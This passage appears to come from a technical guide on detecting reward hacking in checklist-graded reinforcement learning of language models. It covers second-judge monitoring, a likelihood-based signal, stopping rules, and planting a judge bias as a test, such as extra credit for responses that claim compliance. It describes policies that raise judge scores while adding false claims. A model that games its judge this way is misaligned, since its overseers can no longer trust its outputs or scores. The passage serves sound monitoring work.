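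Yang and colleagues keep the checklist fixed but randomly drop 30% or 50% of a prompt's items at each training step, so the policy can't rely on any single item. They drop the same items for every response in the group. This takes one line of code and no extra judging. On ResearchQA, the average score from a stronger judge late in training was 57.4 with half of the items dropped and 50.4 with none dropped. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the gain was only 1.9 points. Dropping items mainly slowed the decline in scores. The ResearchQA run without it had peaked at 67.5 around step 200, so stopping that run there would have helped more than dropping items.

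### A monitoring routine

Stopping training at the peak requires a measurement that the policy isn't being trained to raise. A practitioner can set aside about 300 prompts with checklists, preferably some from a different source than the training prompts. Every 20 to 25 steps, the policy answers these prompts, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. If each training step grades 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, the training judge grades 51,200 responses in 25 steps. A stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per response would add about 12% to the cost of judging.

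The size of the gap between the judges' scores means little, since one judge may be stricter. The warning sign is one score rising while the other falls. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed difference in strictness can't produce this pattern. In their medical run, the second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no second judge. They put the checklist in the policy's instructions, have it write responses, and compare how probable those responses are with and without the checklist in view:

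Δ = average of [log π(response | prompt) − log π(response | prompt, checklist)],

calculated per token. Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, what it would write with the checklist in front of it. Within each run it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. But it can't reveal gaps in the checklist. With the strong judge it kept improving to the end, while checklist-free judges preferred the untrained model.

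A judge that is also being trained needs monitoring too. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train a judge that rewards itself. They decide when to stop training by testing it on 100 prompts with human-checked verdicts, which are never used to compute the reward.

To find gaps in the checklist, a judge has to compare the current policy's answers with the untrained model's without seeing any checklist, and with each pair shown in both orders. One judge isn't enough. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran this comparison on science answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. When judges disagree this much, people have to read the answers and decide.

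The chart that tracks the reward should also show average length, the number of false claims in each response and the error rate. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, responses that met more checklist items contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A chart of error rates alone would not have shown the increase in false claims.

Someone should also read about 20 of the highest-scoring responses at each check, along with some where the two judges disagree most. The reader should form an opinion of each response before seeing the checklist and its verdicts. If a response is bad, the problem is in the judge when some verdicts are wrong, and in the checklist or the formula when they are all correct.

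A workable stopping rule, agreed before training, might be:

1. Save the policy at every check.
2. Stop if the second judge's score goes three checks without a new best, or if the policy loses the checklist-free comparison twice in a row.
3. Return to the saved policy with the best score from the second judge, among those that won the checklist-free comparison.
4. Test it on new prompts, because choosing the best of many checks makes its score look better than it is.

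The rule requires several checks because small changes may be noise. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 3 points.

A practitioner can test the routine by deliberately adding a bias to the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build known biases into a judge to see when the policy starts to exploit them. A short trial run could use a judge that gives extra credit to any response ending in a claim of compliance. If the policy learns to make such claims and the routine doesn't stop the run, the checks are too infrequent or the thresholds too loose.
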